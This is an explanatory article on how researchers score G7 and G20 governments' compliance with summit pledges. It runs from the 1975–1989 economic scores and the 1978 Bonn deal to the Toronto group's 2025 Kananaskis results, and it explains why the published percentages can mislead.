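# Follow-through on G7 and G20 summit commitments

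## Summit pledges, compliance and base rates

The Group of Seven (G7) and the Group of Twenty (G20) are informal forums in which the leaders of large economies meet, normally once a year, to discuss economic policy, security and other cross-border matters. Their summits end with written statements containing pledges, often more than a hundred. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026) reported 148 pledges from the G7's 2025 meeting at Kananaskis, Canada, in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*.

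No court enforces these pledges. Since about 1990, researchers have assessed whether governments keep them, pledge by pledge and member by member, for summits going back to 1975. They define compliance as action by a member government, after the summit, that carries out a pledge.

### The two groups

The United States, France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany held the first summit of what became the G7 in 1975, during a period of recession and high inflation. Canada joined a year later. The European Union has participated fully since 1981 but is not counted among the seven. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the other members suspended it for annexing Crimea, so the group's documents from those years use the name G8. The seven countries produced about 45 percent of the world's output in 2025, according to *What Does the G7 Do?*, a backgrounder from the Council on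 Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

The G20 is newer than the G7 and has a more varied membership. According to the G20 Research Group's *The G20*, it started in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, after the financial crises of the late 1990s, and President George W. Bush first brought its leaders together in Washington in November 2008. Its members are the G7 countries, twelve others (Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey), the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union.

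Both groups have little formal structure. A different member takes the presidency each year, sets the agenda and hosts the summit. In its *G20@20 Review Report*, South Africa's G20 Presidency (2025) defined the G20's informality as the absence of a charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. It said the group decides by consensus, with all members as equals.

The host has a good deal of discretion, including over the guest list. For the G20 summit due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, the United States left out South Africa, a full member, and added Poland, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). The heads of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the United Nations are not on the guest list either, as Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026) reported in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*. Other members objected to South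 Africa's exclusion but had no charter to appeal to.

### How leaders agree on a text

Each leader appoints a personal representative, known as a sherpa, and the sherpas negotiate most of the communiqué in the months before the summit. *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch, 2025) defines a communiqué as an outcome document that all the leaders have negotiated and accepted by consensus. It distinguishes this from a chair's summary, in which the host reports on the discussion and may add views that some of the other leaders do not share. Because a chair's summary does not require consensus, only a communiqué can bind all the leaders.

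Koch (2017) noted in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?* that talks often run until hours before publication. At the G20's New Delhi summit in 2023, the paragraphs on the war in Ukraine alone took 200 hours of negotiation, 300 bilateral meetings and 15 drafts, according to an online post by India's sherpa, Amitabh Kant, reported by NDTV.

Summit texts require consensus, so each member has a veto. Donald Trump refused to sign the communiqué of the G7's 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada. To avoid a repeat the following year, Emmanuel Macron dispensed with the sherpas' draft, and the leaders wrote a single page themselves, according to Agence Europe's *A final declaration developed in an innovative way*. When G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta in October 2026, they could not agree on a joint text and settled for a chair's statement, as Lee (2026) reported in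 *G20 foreign ministers to end Atlanta meeting without consensus on key issues*. The veto probably also weakens the pledges that members do adopt. A government that dislikes a pledge can hold out for a softer verb or the omission of a date, and the others may accept the weaker wording to keep the pledge in the text.

In 2025 and 2026, the G7 published separate statements on particular topics instead of a single joint communiqué. A topical statement that all the leaders have negotiated still meets Warren and Koch's definition, so the change matters less for the study of compliance than headlines suggested. The 148 pledges from Kananaskis come from such statements.

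### Why the pledges bind politically and not legally

Unlike a treaty, a summit communiqué creates no legal duties. Governments sign a treaty, parliaments usually have to ratify it, and a state that breaks it may have to answer to a tribunal or to the other parties. A communiqué goes through none of these steps. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *The Group of Seven*, G7 decisions have no legal force but carry considerable political weight because of the members' combined economic and political power. Scholars call such rules "soft law".

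Reputation is the remaining incentive to comply. Leaders have put their names to a public text, they will face the same colleagues a year later, and journalists and opposition parties at home can quote the text against them. John Kirton, the political scientist who leads the summit research at the University of Toronto, goes further in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). He argues that leaders would hardly spend so much time on the wording of commitments if they did not intend to comply, and that the long negotiations confirm they are willing and able to do so.

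The first half of that is plausible, but the second half claims too much. Kant's 200 hours went into finding words about a war on which the members were bitterly divided, and such long bargaining is evidence of disagreement at least as much as of resolve. A leader can also gain from the announcement itself, whatever happens afterward. Researchers have to establish willingness to comply, so they cannot assume it.

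### What counts as a commitment

Communiqués mix promises with praise, diagnosis and advice to others. Before anyone can score compliance, somebody has to pick out the promises, and the Toronto researchers do so with five tests. A sentence or clause is a commitment if it is:

- discrete, meaning that it names an action or a goal that a coder can separate from its neighbours;
- precise enough for a coder to identify and measure what the leaders promised ("prosperity" on its own usually fails, while "growth" passes, because gross domestic product measures it);
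- politically binding, which depends mostly on the verb: "pledge" and "will" oblige the speaker, some verbs more strongly than others, whereas "welcome" and "note" do not;
- future-oriented, so that a promise to continue an existing policy counts and applause for past work does not;
- collective, in that the leaders bind their own governments, or institutions that their governments control.

The Global Governance Program gives "We strongly encourage closer cooperation between the IMF and World Bank" as an example of a commitment. G7 governments have predominant influence in both institutions and can make the cooperation happen. The program does not count a sentence in which the leaders "encourage the developing countries" to take on more obligations under the world trade rules, although the verb is the same. That sentence fails the collective test because the developing countries would have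 to act, and G7 governments do not govern them.

Even the sentence that passes has no target or date, and "closer" could mean almost anything. With a bar this low, the list of commitments includes very different kinds of pledges. One of the Kananaskis pledges that the Toronto analysts chose for scoring refers to halting and reversing deforestation by 2030. In another, the leaders only "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East". The coding rules treat "peace" on its own as usually too general to measure. This pledge presumably passed because it names a region, but another coder might have rejected it.

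Coders also have to decide where one commitment stops and the next begins. Under the Toronto rules, a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and through alternative sources counts as two commitments because it names two measurable instruments, but a pledge to tackle all sources of terrorist financing, "including" seven listed ones, counts as one. These choices change the totals and any percentage calculated from them. The Toronto researchers have published both 148 and 150 as the number of commitments made at Kananaskis.

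### Action, cause and outcome

Suppose the leaders of several countries pledge in June to expand measles vaccination so that deaths from the disease halve within five years. The following spring, one of the governments opens 200 new clinics. It has acted, but perhaps not because of the pledge, since its health ministry had drawn up the plan and found the money a year before the summit. Whether the goal is reached depends on the number of deaths five years on, which an outbreak that began abroad could raise however many clinics the government opened. A neighbouring country might do nothing and still see deaths halve because the price of the vaccine fell.

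The three questions need different evidence, and compliance scores deal with the first. The Global Governance Program asks its analysts to look for deliberate new effort after the summit, but it does not require proof that the pledge caused the effort, and a government that fulfils a pledge by chance may count as complying. If the leaders promise to ratify a treaty, even a member that ratified it years ago receives full marks, as long as it does not withdraw. Kirton defends this on the grounds that staying in is itself a decision. That is fair if the aim is to record whether members are doing what they promised. But the rule also lets a member earn a perfect score without doing anything new, so such a score does not show that the summit had an effect.

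Evidence that a pledge caused a government to act is harder to find. The same promise often appears in a national budget speech or in the decisions of another international body, and any of these might have led the government to act. Researchers can use process tracing, which follows a decision through documents and interviews to see what prompted it. They can also compare governments that made the pledge with similar ones that did not, or compare the same government before and after the pledge. Kirton concedes that without detailed process tracing, nobody can assume that a summit commitment fully caused the behaviour that matches it.

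Answering the third question requires an outcome measure, a figure such as aid spent or trade barriers imposed that shows whether the promised result came about. In 2014 the G20 leaders adopted a plan to add 2.1 percent to their combined output by 2018, and they missed the target, according to CFR. Governments may still have carried out most of the reforms in the plan, but the reforms may have done less for growth than their economists had hoped, or events elsewhere may have outweighed the gain. The Toronto researchers classify such results separately, as "third-order compliance", and leave them out of the main scores.

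### The scoring projects

Most of the record comes from three bodies of work. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored the economic commitments made at the summits from 1975 to 1989 and devised the approach that later projects adapted. The G7 Research Group, founded at the University of Toronto in 1987, has published annual reports since 1996 that rate each member's compliance with selected commitments as full, partial or absent. Its sister organisation, the G20 Research Group, has done the same for the G20 since the leaders' first summit in 2008.

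The Toronto groups rely on volunteers, many of them students, who work from public documents and news reports. They cannot score every commitment, so for Kananaskis they chose 20 of the 148. They choose commitments for their importance and to cover a range of subjects, not at random, so the average score for those 20 may not be representative of the rest.

### Reference classes and base rates

Forecasters use records like this one to calculate base rates. They first choose a reference class, the set of past cases they consider similar enough to a new case to be informative about it. The base rate is the share of those cases in which a defined event happened. If governments had promised new laws at 40 earlier summits and passed them within two years after 26 of them, the base rate would be 65 percent. When a government promised another law, a forecaster would start from that number and then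 adjust for whatever is unusual about the new promise.

The base rate depends on how the forecaster defines the class and the event. Restricting the class to promises with a deadline might reduce the 40 cases to 12 and move the rate a long way in either direction. The rate will also be higher if the event is "the government took some step towards the law" than if it is "the law passed", and lowest if it is "the law worked".

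The G7 and G20 are an obvious source of base rates for compliance with declarations on artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have held only four global AI summits, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, the last in February 2026 (Nolan 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), so forecasters have almost no history of AI summits from which to judge whether signatories will do what they announced. The G7 and G20 provide five decades of history with many of the same governments. Their declarations are also adopted by consensus, have no legal force and leave each signatory to carry out its own part.

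The likeness is only partial. G7 leaders meet every year and bargain over many subjects at once, so a government that breaks a promise on one subject can lose something on another. A looser gathering may lack that pressure to comply. The available scores also measure government action rather than outcomes. They may help estimate the probability that a safety institute will open, but even a high compliance average gives no base rate for whether the institute will make AI systems safer.

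## The first scores: economic declarations of 1975 to 1989

In the late 1980s, observers disagreed about whether governments kept their summit promises. Peter Hajnal, who compiled the summit documents, wrote in 1989 that the summits generally "make decisions that stick". In 1988 the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had charged that governments either ignored their joint obligations or carried them out with disastrous consequences. The economists von Furstenberg and Daniels pointed out in *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?* (1992) that neither had stated what counted as keeping a promise. They devised a standard and applied it to the first fifteen summits.

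### From promise to score

The first scores were based only on each summit's economic communiqué, not on statements or press releases issued before or after it. *G8 Summits and Compliance* (Kokotsis and Daniels 1999) reports that an undertaking qualified only if it was concrete enough to quantify. It could be a policy measure, such as a budget package, or a policy outcome, such as lower inflation. Over the fifteen summits, 209 undertakings qualified, with a high of 26 at Bonn in 1978 and a low of four at Tokyo in 1986. Nearly all concerned outcomes; only ten were direct policy measures, and 84 dealt with inflation.

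The score compares the change a country achieved with the change it promised:

score = (actual value − starting value) ÷ (promised value − starting value)

Their example is a country that is growing by 3 percent a year and promises 5 percent for the next. If growth reaches 4 percent, the country has achieved one of the two promised percentage points and scores (4 − 3) ÷ (5 − 3) = 0.5. If growth stays at 3 percent, the score is 0, and if it falls to 2 percent, the score is −0.5. Scores range from −1 to +1. Growth of 7 percent scores no higher than growth of 5 percent, on the grounds that more change than promised is not necessarily better.

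The units cancel out, so scores for inflation, oil imports and budget deficits can be averaged together. Von Furstenberg and Daniels made no allowance for bad luck. They argued that leaders presumably know the risks when they make a precise and unqualified promise, so it is fair to hold them to the result.

### The averages

The average score for all 209 undertakings was 0.317. If the promises had no predictive value, the scores would have scattered around zero, and an average above about 0.14 would have been unlikely to occur by chance. The promises therefore had some predictive value. Von Furstenberg and Daniels declined to say whether that was because governments made an effort or because governments were good at forecasting changes that were coming anyway.

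Individual subjects are harder to judge. The last column of this table gives the average score a subject needed for chance to be an unlikely explanation. This threshold is twice the standard error that von Furstenberg and Daniels calculated, or two and a half times for groups of seven or fewer, as they advised.

| Subject | Undertakings | Average score | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 7 | 0.758 | 1.02 |
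| Energy | 25 | 0.668 | 0.41 |
| Real growth | 18 | 0.432 | 0.49 |
| Demand composition | 7 | 0.268 | 1.02 |
| Interest rates | 21 | 0.266 | 0.45 |
| Aid and schedules | 5 | 0.265 | 1.25 |
| Fiscal adjustment | 40 | 0.263 | 0.32 |
| Inflation | 84 | 0.222 | 0.22 |
| Exchange rates | 2 | −0.720 | 2.50 |

Energy is the only subject that passes comfortably. Trade has a higher average, but it comes from only seven undertakings, mostly Japanese promises of restraint. With so few cases, even the maximum average of 1 would not have passed. The trade scores were close together, though, which makes a fluke less likely. The exchange-rate figure comes from two undertakings and means very little. Inflation had the most influence on the overall average, which rises to 0.381 without it and falls to 0.269 without energy.

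The energy result may flatter the governments. Oil prices rose steeply in 1979, and dear oil would have cut imports whatever governments did.

Britain had the highest average score (0.411), followed by Canada (0.391), West Germany (0.340), the United States (0.286), Italy (0.281), Japan (0.269) and France (0.239). The gap between first and last is smaller than the standard error of either country's average, and von Furstenberg and Daniels warned against making much of small differences. Kokotsis and Daniels printed a slightly revised set of these scores, 203 in all, in which the United States falls from fourth place to sixth.

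Others still looked for a pattern. Kirton (2006), in *Explaining Compliance with G8 Financial and Development Commitments*, suggested that scholars who stress national power would notice that the strongest member ranked near the bottom and the weakest near the top, while students of domestic institutions would notice that presidential systems ranked at the bottom and parliamentary ones at the top. The scores are not significantly correlated with the size of a country's economy. France has since risen far in the rankings. In *G7 France* (2026), a volume for that year's summit at Évian, it shares second place on macroeconomic pledges under the Toronto scoring.

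The scores did not support two other common expectations. In the revised set, joint undertakings averaged 0.314 and single-country ones 0.306, although economists had expected governments to shirk joint promises and leave the work to one another. Direct policy measures averaged 0.278, against 0.319 for everything else, although economists had expected leaders to keep promises about policies they controlled more faithfully than promises about the economy at large. The sample included only ten direct policy measures, so the second comparison is weak evidence.

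Von Furstenberg and Daniels later assessed how ambitious the promises were by comparing them with forecasts that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had published at about the same time. They rejected the hypothesis that the summits had neither ambition nor effect. Kokotsis and Daniels concluded that the promises were ambitious and that compliance was low but positive. This contradicts the sherpa who said in 1997 that summits "under-promise and over-deliver".

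### Percentages and what they measure

Kokotsis and Daniels wrote the average of 0.317 as 32 percent and took it to mean that governments had delivered roughly a third of what they promised. The Toronto groups also score from −1 to +1, but they convert their averages to percentages from 0 to 100, so a score of 0 becomes 50 percent. Converted the same way, 0.317 becomes (0.317 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100, or about 66 percent.

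The difference is large enough to mislead readers. West Germany's early average of 0.340 would be 34 percent in the older style. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) reports 78 percent compliance for Germany on commitments made between 1983 and 2013. Comparing the two figures would suggest that German compliance had more than doubled, but on a common scale it rose from 67 percent to 78 percent.

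Even the figures 67 and 78 measure different things. Von Furstenberg and Daniels mostly scored economic results, whereas the Toronto groups score what governments do. At first the Toronto groups gave no credit for success by chance, according to the G7 Research Group's *Background on Compliance Assessments*. If a government promises lower inflation, raises taxes and cuts spending, but a jump in oil prices pushes inflation up, Toronto analysts could give it full marks for the effort. The older method might give it −1, and might give +1 to a government that did nothing but benefited from a fall in oil prices.

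Results are usually harder to deliver than actions, so the older method probably produces lower scores for the same conduct. Toronto's own scores offer some support for this. According to *G7 France*, a pledge to restore growth to the level expected before the Covid-19 pandemic reached 50 percent compliance. A 1999 pledge to pursue policies that supported domestic demand reached 100 percent.

### The Bonn summit of 1978

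The 1978 Bonn summit shows how much the two kinds of measurement can differ. At the London summit a year earlier, West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt had assured his colleagues that his economy would grow by 5 percent in 1977. It grew by 2.4 percent, according to Time's *West Germans fear inflation more than U.S. displeasure*. Japan had pledged 6.7 percent growth for its 1977 fiscal year, according to a follow-up report in U.S. State Department records, and reached about 5.4 percent.

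The United States and the weaker economies wanted West Germany and Japan to act as "locomotives", expanding demand at home so that their imports would help other economies grow. The Germans and the Japanese objected that prudently managed economies should not have to bail out spendthrifts. They also complained about American oil imports, which President Jimmy Carter could do little about while his energy program was stuck in Congress.

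The leaders agreed to exchange commitments. In the *Declaration, Bonn Summit* (1978), reproduced by The World and Japan Database, West Germany committed to propose to its legislature, by the end of August, extra measures worth up to 1 percent of national output. The United States would raise the price of its oil, which federal controls held down, to the world level by the end of 1980. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, said he was determined to achieve growth about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's, and promised to decide in August or September whether that required further measures. France, Italy and Canada also made numerical pledges.

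Several of these numbers entered the text only at the last session. In the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*, Carter asks Schmidt for "the most exciting figure" he would be willing to mention, and Schmidt replies that the American delegation had asked him to take the figure out. Fukuda did not want the declaration to name Japan's 7 percent growth target because no other country would have one. He accepted the wording "1.5 percentage points higher", though he had just pointed out that anyone could add 1.5 to 5.4. He also told the others they could quote him on the 7 percent.

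The follow-through was impressive by summit standards. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, drew on research with his fellow political scientist C. Randall Henning and reported that the governments had carried out virtually every part of the package. In April 1979, Carter decided to lift the oil price controls in stages, on a schedule that would bring American prices to the world level by October 1981, about nine months after the deadline and well after the 1980 election. Putnam counted that pledge as fulfilled, though a strict scorer might not.

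Bonn averaged only 0.363 on von Furstenberg and Daniels's method, according to figures compiled by Kirton, hardly better than the average for all fifteen summits. Kirton compared this with the A that Nicholas Bayne, a former British diplomat, gave the same summit. The two assessments are compatible, because a country could keep its pledge and still score poorly on the economists' formula. Putnam described Japan as pledging new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, so making those efforts was enough to fulfil the pledge. Under the formula, with a starting value of 5.4 percent and a target of 6.9 percent, growth of 6 percent would have earned 0.4, and unchanged growth would have earned zero however much Japan's government spent.

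### Whether the summit caused the policies

Putnam and Henning argued that the Bonn summit led the main governments to adopt policies they would not otherwise have pursued, at least not on the same scale or at the same time. They also argued that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority inside each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding.

In West Germany, officials in the Chancellor's Office and the Economics Ministry favoured a stimulus, as did the trade unions and Schmidt's Social Democrats. The Finance Ministry, the central bank and the Free Democrats, the junior coalition party, opposed it. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but acted reluctant in public and let others push him into it. In Japan, business groups and the trade ministry used American pressure as an argument against the finance ministry. One finance official put the causes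 at 70 percent foreign pressure and 30 percent internal politics, while a trade official guessed half and half. American negotiators even invited their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil imports.

Timothy Heeney (1988) was less impressed by Bonn, arguing in *Canadian Foreign Policy and the Seven Power Summits* that the countries' policies had probably converged more than they had really been coordinated. Pierre Trudeau, for example, tightened Canada's budget when he came home, but Heeney thought Trudeau had much more likely settled on this course beforehand and used the summit to refine it.

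For a secondary player such as Canada, that is persuasive. The American case is harder to explain away. Congress had blocked oil decontrol under three presidents, and both supporters and opponents told researchers that the Bonn commitment was central to the administration's argument in the winter of 1978–79. Putnam admits that it is difficult to establish what would have happened without a summit. But testimony from the losing side is about as good as such evidence gets, and it suggests that a summit pledge can sway a government that is already divided. It gives little reason to expect the same where nobody in government wants the policy.

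The deal's reputation did not last. Bayne and Putnam wrote in *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* that a more austere strategy took over after the second oil shock. Frankel (2015) noted that the Germans came to regret the deal because stimulus turned out to be the wrong aim in a period of high inflation. Compliance scores don't measure whether a commitment was good policy. Daniels examined that question separately in a 1993 book, where he checked 18 economic relationships that the communiqués relied on against the empirical research. He judged seven of them well advised and ten arguable.

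### Later explanations

Quan Li, a political scientist, reanalyzed von Furstenberg and Daniels's data in 2001 to find out why governments kept some promises better than others. In Kirton's summary, Li found that governments complied more with their inflation pledges when other governments reciprocated. They complied less under divided or coalition government and when conditions were uncertain. According to Kirton and Cormier, the reciprocity result held only for inflation. This may be due to sample size, because no other subject had even half as many undertakings.

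Reciprocity is a plausible motive among leaders who meet every year, but it is hard to detect in these data. A rise in oil prices pushes up inflation in all seven countries at once, so scores based on results would fall together even if no government paid attention to the others. Any test has to separate reciprocity from these shared shocks.

Ella Kokotsis used a different method and covered a different period. She scored the actions of the largest and smallest G7 economies, the United States and Canada, from 1988 to 1995 on 83 commitments: 34 on climate change, 15 on biodiversity, 13 on the debts of developing countries and 21 on assistance to Russia. She used only three marks (−1, 0 and +1), which the Toronto groups later adopted. She also marked more strictly than her predecessors, as Kirton and Cormier observed, because she gave −1 to a government that did nothing, whereas no change scored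 0 under the earlier formula.

The overall score was 0.43, with Canada at 0.53 and the United States at 0.34. Scores varied much more by subject than by country, from 0.81 for assistance to Russia and 0.73 for debt to 0.34 for climate change and −0.13 for biodiversity.

Kokotsis traced these differences to institutions, drawing partly on interviews with officials. Finance ministries handled debt and aid to Russia. They had established procedures, met their G7 counterparts several times a year, and could work through the IMF and the World Bank, where G7 governments are the main shareholders. Environment ministries were newer and poorer, and relied on United Nations agencies in which each country has one vote. Canada also had a permanent office to follow up summit commitments, while the United States had none. An American official told her that "the energy falls off dramatically post-summit".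 Environmental compliance improved from 1992, when the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro produced conventions on climate and biodiversity and G7 environment ministers began to meet regularly.

The account fits the interviews, but a comparison of two countries on four subjects can't rule out many other explanations. Canada and the United States differ in many ways besides a coordinating office. Also, a government can deliver debt relief and aid by deciding to spend money, whereas lower emissions depend on millions of firms and households.

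Kirton nevertheless joined the series and described compliance as rising from 31 percent in the first period to 39 percent in Kokotsis's and 46 percent for 1996 to 2005. (The 39 percent differs from her 0.43 because it is an average of seven yearly scores.) Kokotsis and Daniels had already warned that the first two periods could not be compared directly because their scales differed. The scores for the first period covered seven countries and measured results on inflation and growth, while those for the second covered two countries and measured actions on debt and the environment. Any of these differences could have moved the average by eight points even if no government had become more reliable.

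## The 2025 Kananaskis G7 summit and the Toronto scoring method

The Toronto groups adopted Kokotsis's three marks and began applying her method every year, with a coding manual and teams of volunteers. Their work on the Kananaskis summit, held from 15 to 17 June 2025, shows how they turn a summit's statements into a single percentage.

### Choosing 20 pledges out of 148

After coders counted 148 commitments, the G7 Research Group had to choose which ones to follow for the next year. The number it follows depends mostly on how many analysts it has. Under the Global Governance Program's rules, the group's leaders and their colleagues at partner institutions rank the commitments and agree on a set. Their first criterion is importance to the summit and to the world. They also try to include at least two commitments from each of the summit's priority themes, at least one from each document that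 contains any, and at least one from each item on the G7's traditional agenda, such as trade, energy, terrorism and arms control. Each document's share of the selection should roughly match its share of all the commitments.

These aims can conflict. The Kananaskis leaders offered much less on traditional subjects than on new ones, and the selection followed their priorities. According to *G7 France*, six of the 20 pledges concerned the digital economy and four the environment. Regional security, development, migration and transnational repression (the harassment of exiles and critics abroad by foreign governments) had two each, and infrastructure and trade in critical minerals had one each. None concerned macroeconomic policy, terrorism or arms control.

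The selectors may also prefer commitments that governments can keep, at least to a measurable degree, within a year, and those for which reliable information is available. This is practical, but it probably raises the average, because a pledge that takes ten years to carry out, or that governments act on in secret, is less likely to be sampled. The program calls the sample a representative subset but acknowledges that the selection is not random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the average.

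### Writing the guidelines

For each selected pledge, the researchers write guidelines that break the text into elements, define its terms and set out what earns each mark. One of the Kananaskis pledges was to help people acquire the skills for new jobs in quantum technology, "including women as well as communities left behind by globalization". The guidelines published by van Nieuwstadt and Goheen divide this pledge into nine elements: two target groups, three goals (supporting initiatives, exchanging best practices and promoting workforce policies) and four instruments (apprenticeships, science and computing education, mentorship, and skills for the quantum sector).

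To earn full marks, a government had to address both target groups, take at least three strong actions that covered at least two of the goals, and support at least three of the instruments. Substantial funding for a national training program counted as strong. A conference that led to no new initiative counted as weak, as did a mentorship program confined to elite universities. Three weak actions could be enough for partial compliance.

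The guidelines are detailed but still leave room for inconsistency. Their prose allows partial compliance for a single strong action, but the scoring box below it requires two. Read literally, the box also makes any three of the four instruments enough for full marks, so a government could earn them without training anyone for quantum work, even though the definitions tie workforce policies to that sector. The first piece of evidence for Canada's full mark is a grant of 656,053 Canadian dollars for a project on workplaces for women with episodic disabilities. The grant helps one of the target groups but has no obvious connection to quantum technology.

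### Gathering the evidence

For the final report, analysts counted actions taken between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026. The program tells them to look first at government press releases, then at information from international organisations, and then at major news outlets, and to use online sources so that readers can check the findings. They collect material for two to five months and start compiling it a week or two before their deadline. The final report is 671 pages long, and the group received no direct funding for it.

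Many kinds of action can count toward a member's score, including action by a state or province. A minister's speech reaffirming the pledge is the weakest evidence, and new budgets, programs and laws are stronger. If the leaders pledged to attend a meeting, a member earns +1 when its leader goes, 0 when a deputy goes and −1 when it sends a lower official or nobody.

The rule for the European Union shows how much weight the method gives to effort. If the EU adopts a directive and most of its G7 member states fail to write it into national law, this counts as partial compliance by the EU. If the EU then takes legal action against most of them, this counts as full compliance, even though they still have not written the directive into law.

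Starting from press releases probably favours the governments, because ministries announce new programs but rarely announce when old ones lapse. News coverage can correct for this on prominent subjects such as sanctions, but few newspapers follow apprenticeship schemes closely enough to notice when one fails.

### From eight marks to a percentage

Each member receives one mark for each pledge. A mark of +1 means full or nearly full compliance, and −1 means no compliance or action against the pledge. A mark of 0 covers partial compliance, work in progress, and cases where something outside the executive's control, such as the constitution, prevented the government from acting. Analysts average the marks and convert the average to the scale from 0 to 100 percent.

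The Kananaskis pledge with the lowest score concerned critical minerals, such as lithium and the rare earths. The leaders promised to develop a roadmap to promote "standards-based markets", in which prices would reflect the cost of mining and processing the minerals responsibly. They said the roadmap would set criteria for a minimum standard and that they would evaluate the effects on markets.

In the final report, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen gave Canada, Italy, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU 0 on this pledge, and France, Germany and Japan −1. The total is −3, so the average across the eight members is −0.375, which the report rounds to −0.38. As a percentage, that is (−0.375 + 1) ÷ 2 × 100, or about 31 percent. At the interim stage Italy had also received −1, so the average was −4 ÷ 8 = −0.50, or 25 percent.

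These marks are surprisingly harsh. The G7 leaders had told their ministers to produce the roadmap before the end of 2025, and the ministers published the G7's *Roadmap to Promote Standards-based Markets for Critical Minerals* (2025) on 31 October, two months before the interim cut-off. If the pledge was to write a roadmap, every member could fairly claim at least partial compliance.

The second half of the pledge may explain the score, because the ministers left the criteria to be developed later. On the day of publication, Omstead (2025) quoted the University of Ottawa professor Wolfgang Alschner in The Canadian Press as saying that "much policy work remains to be done", particularly on market standards. The researchers may also have read the pledge as more ambitious than its text requires. In *G7 France*, the Toronto group's chapter on trade describes it as a commitment to establish standards-based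 markets, which is much harder than planning them. Under that reading, 31 percent is reasonable. Analysts who held the members only to the words "develop a roadmap" could have given a far higher score.

### The results

Across all 20 pledges, the members averaged +0.61, or 80 percent. The table counts the marks each member received in the final report and also lists each member's interim percentage.

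| Member | Full (+1) | Partial (0) | None (−1) | Average | Final | Interim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18 | 2 | 0 | +0.90 | 95% | 93% |
| Canada | 17 | 3 | 0 | +0.85 | 93% | 93% |
| United Kingdom | 16 | 4 | 0 | +0.80 | 90% | 88% |
| Germany | 13 | 5 | 2 | +0.55 | 78% | 65% |
| Italy | 12 | 7 | 1 | +0.55 | 78% | 65% |
| France | 11 | 7 | 2 | +0.45 | 73% | 60% |
| United States | 12 | 5 | 3 | +0.45 | 73% | 75% |
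| Japan | 7 | 12 | 1 | +0.30 | 65% | 63% |
| All members | 106 | 45 | 9 | +0.61 | 80% | 75% |

The pledges on biodiversity, investment in quantum technology, border management and infrastructure in developing countries each scored 100 percent. The pledge to close digital divides scored 94 percent, and the two on wildfires scored 69 percent each. The pledges on support for countries in debt and a common understanding of transnational repression scored 56 percent each, and the critical minerals roadmap came last with 31 percent.

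The average had been 75 percent in the interim report, which covered the period up to 28 December 2025 (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report*). Between the two reports, 19 of the 160 marks rose by one step and one fell. The mark that fell was the United States' on peace in the Middle East, which dropped from +1 to −1, probably because of the war the country led against Iran. Scores usually rise after the interim report because governments have had more time to act. But for the previous summit, the American average fell from 95 percent in the interim report to 75 percent in the final one, as Donald Trump's administration replaced Joe Biden's.

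Kananaskis scored lower than any of the four summits before it. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, put compliance at 92 percent for Apulia, after 90 percent for both Cornwall in 2021 and Elmau in 2022, and 96 percent for Hiroshima in 2023. The United States accounted for little of the drop in 2025, since its score fell only two points from the final Apulia figure. Japan fell from 90 percent to 65, and Germany, France and Italy each lost between 15 and 17 points.

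A change in the pledges may explain much of the fall from 92 percent to 80. Four of the 20 Kananaskis pledges closely match ones that the group scored after Apulia, on digital divides, border management, migrant smuggling and infrastructure. Average compliance on these four rose from 89 percent to 95. Compliance fell on two looser matches, from 100 percent to 75 on forests and from 100 to 81 on the Middle East, where the Apulia pledge was about a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine and the Kananaskis one was about peace in the region. Several of the lowest-scoring Kananaskis pledges, including the minerals roadmap and those on wildfires and transnational repression, had no counterpart in the Apulia sample. The fall in the average therefore does not establish that members became less reliable in 2025, though they may have.

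### Why 80 percent does not mean that members kept 80 percent of their pledges

Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, said at Schloss Elmau in June 2015 that independent institutions were monitoring "which objectives of our G7 meetings we actually achieve". She put the rate at about 80 percent and credited the University of Toronto. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen reprinted her remark at the front of the Kananaskis report. The percentage does not measure how many objectives the G7 achieved, though it is natural to read it that way.

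The conversion formula gives half credit for each partial mark and none for a complete failure, which is marked −1. At Kananaskis, members earned full marks in 106 of 160 cases (66 percent), partial marks in 45 (28 percent) and −1 in nine (about 6 percent). Adding half of the 28 percent to the 66 percent gives a score of 80 percent. A summit with 128 full marks and 32 complete failures would also score 80 percent, as would one with 96 full marks, 64 partial marks and no failures.

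Japan is the extreme case. It fully complied with seven of 20 pledges, but its score of 65 percent could be read to mean that it kept about two in three. Partial marks on 12 pledges account for 30 of the 65 points.

The figure falls much further, to 20 percent (4 of 20 pledges), if a pledge counts as kept only when every member has carried it out. If partial compliance is enough, members complied in 151 of 160 cases, or 94 percent. A forecaster could take a base rate of 20, 66 or 94 percent from the same table, depending on the event being forecast, but the published 80 percent isn't the frequency of any event.

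The half credit also makes the decline since Apulia look smaller. Members' share of full marks fell 18 points, from 84 percent (134 of 160 cases) for Apulia to 66 percent for Kananaskis, while the published score fell 12 points.

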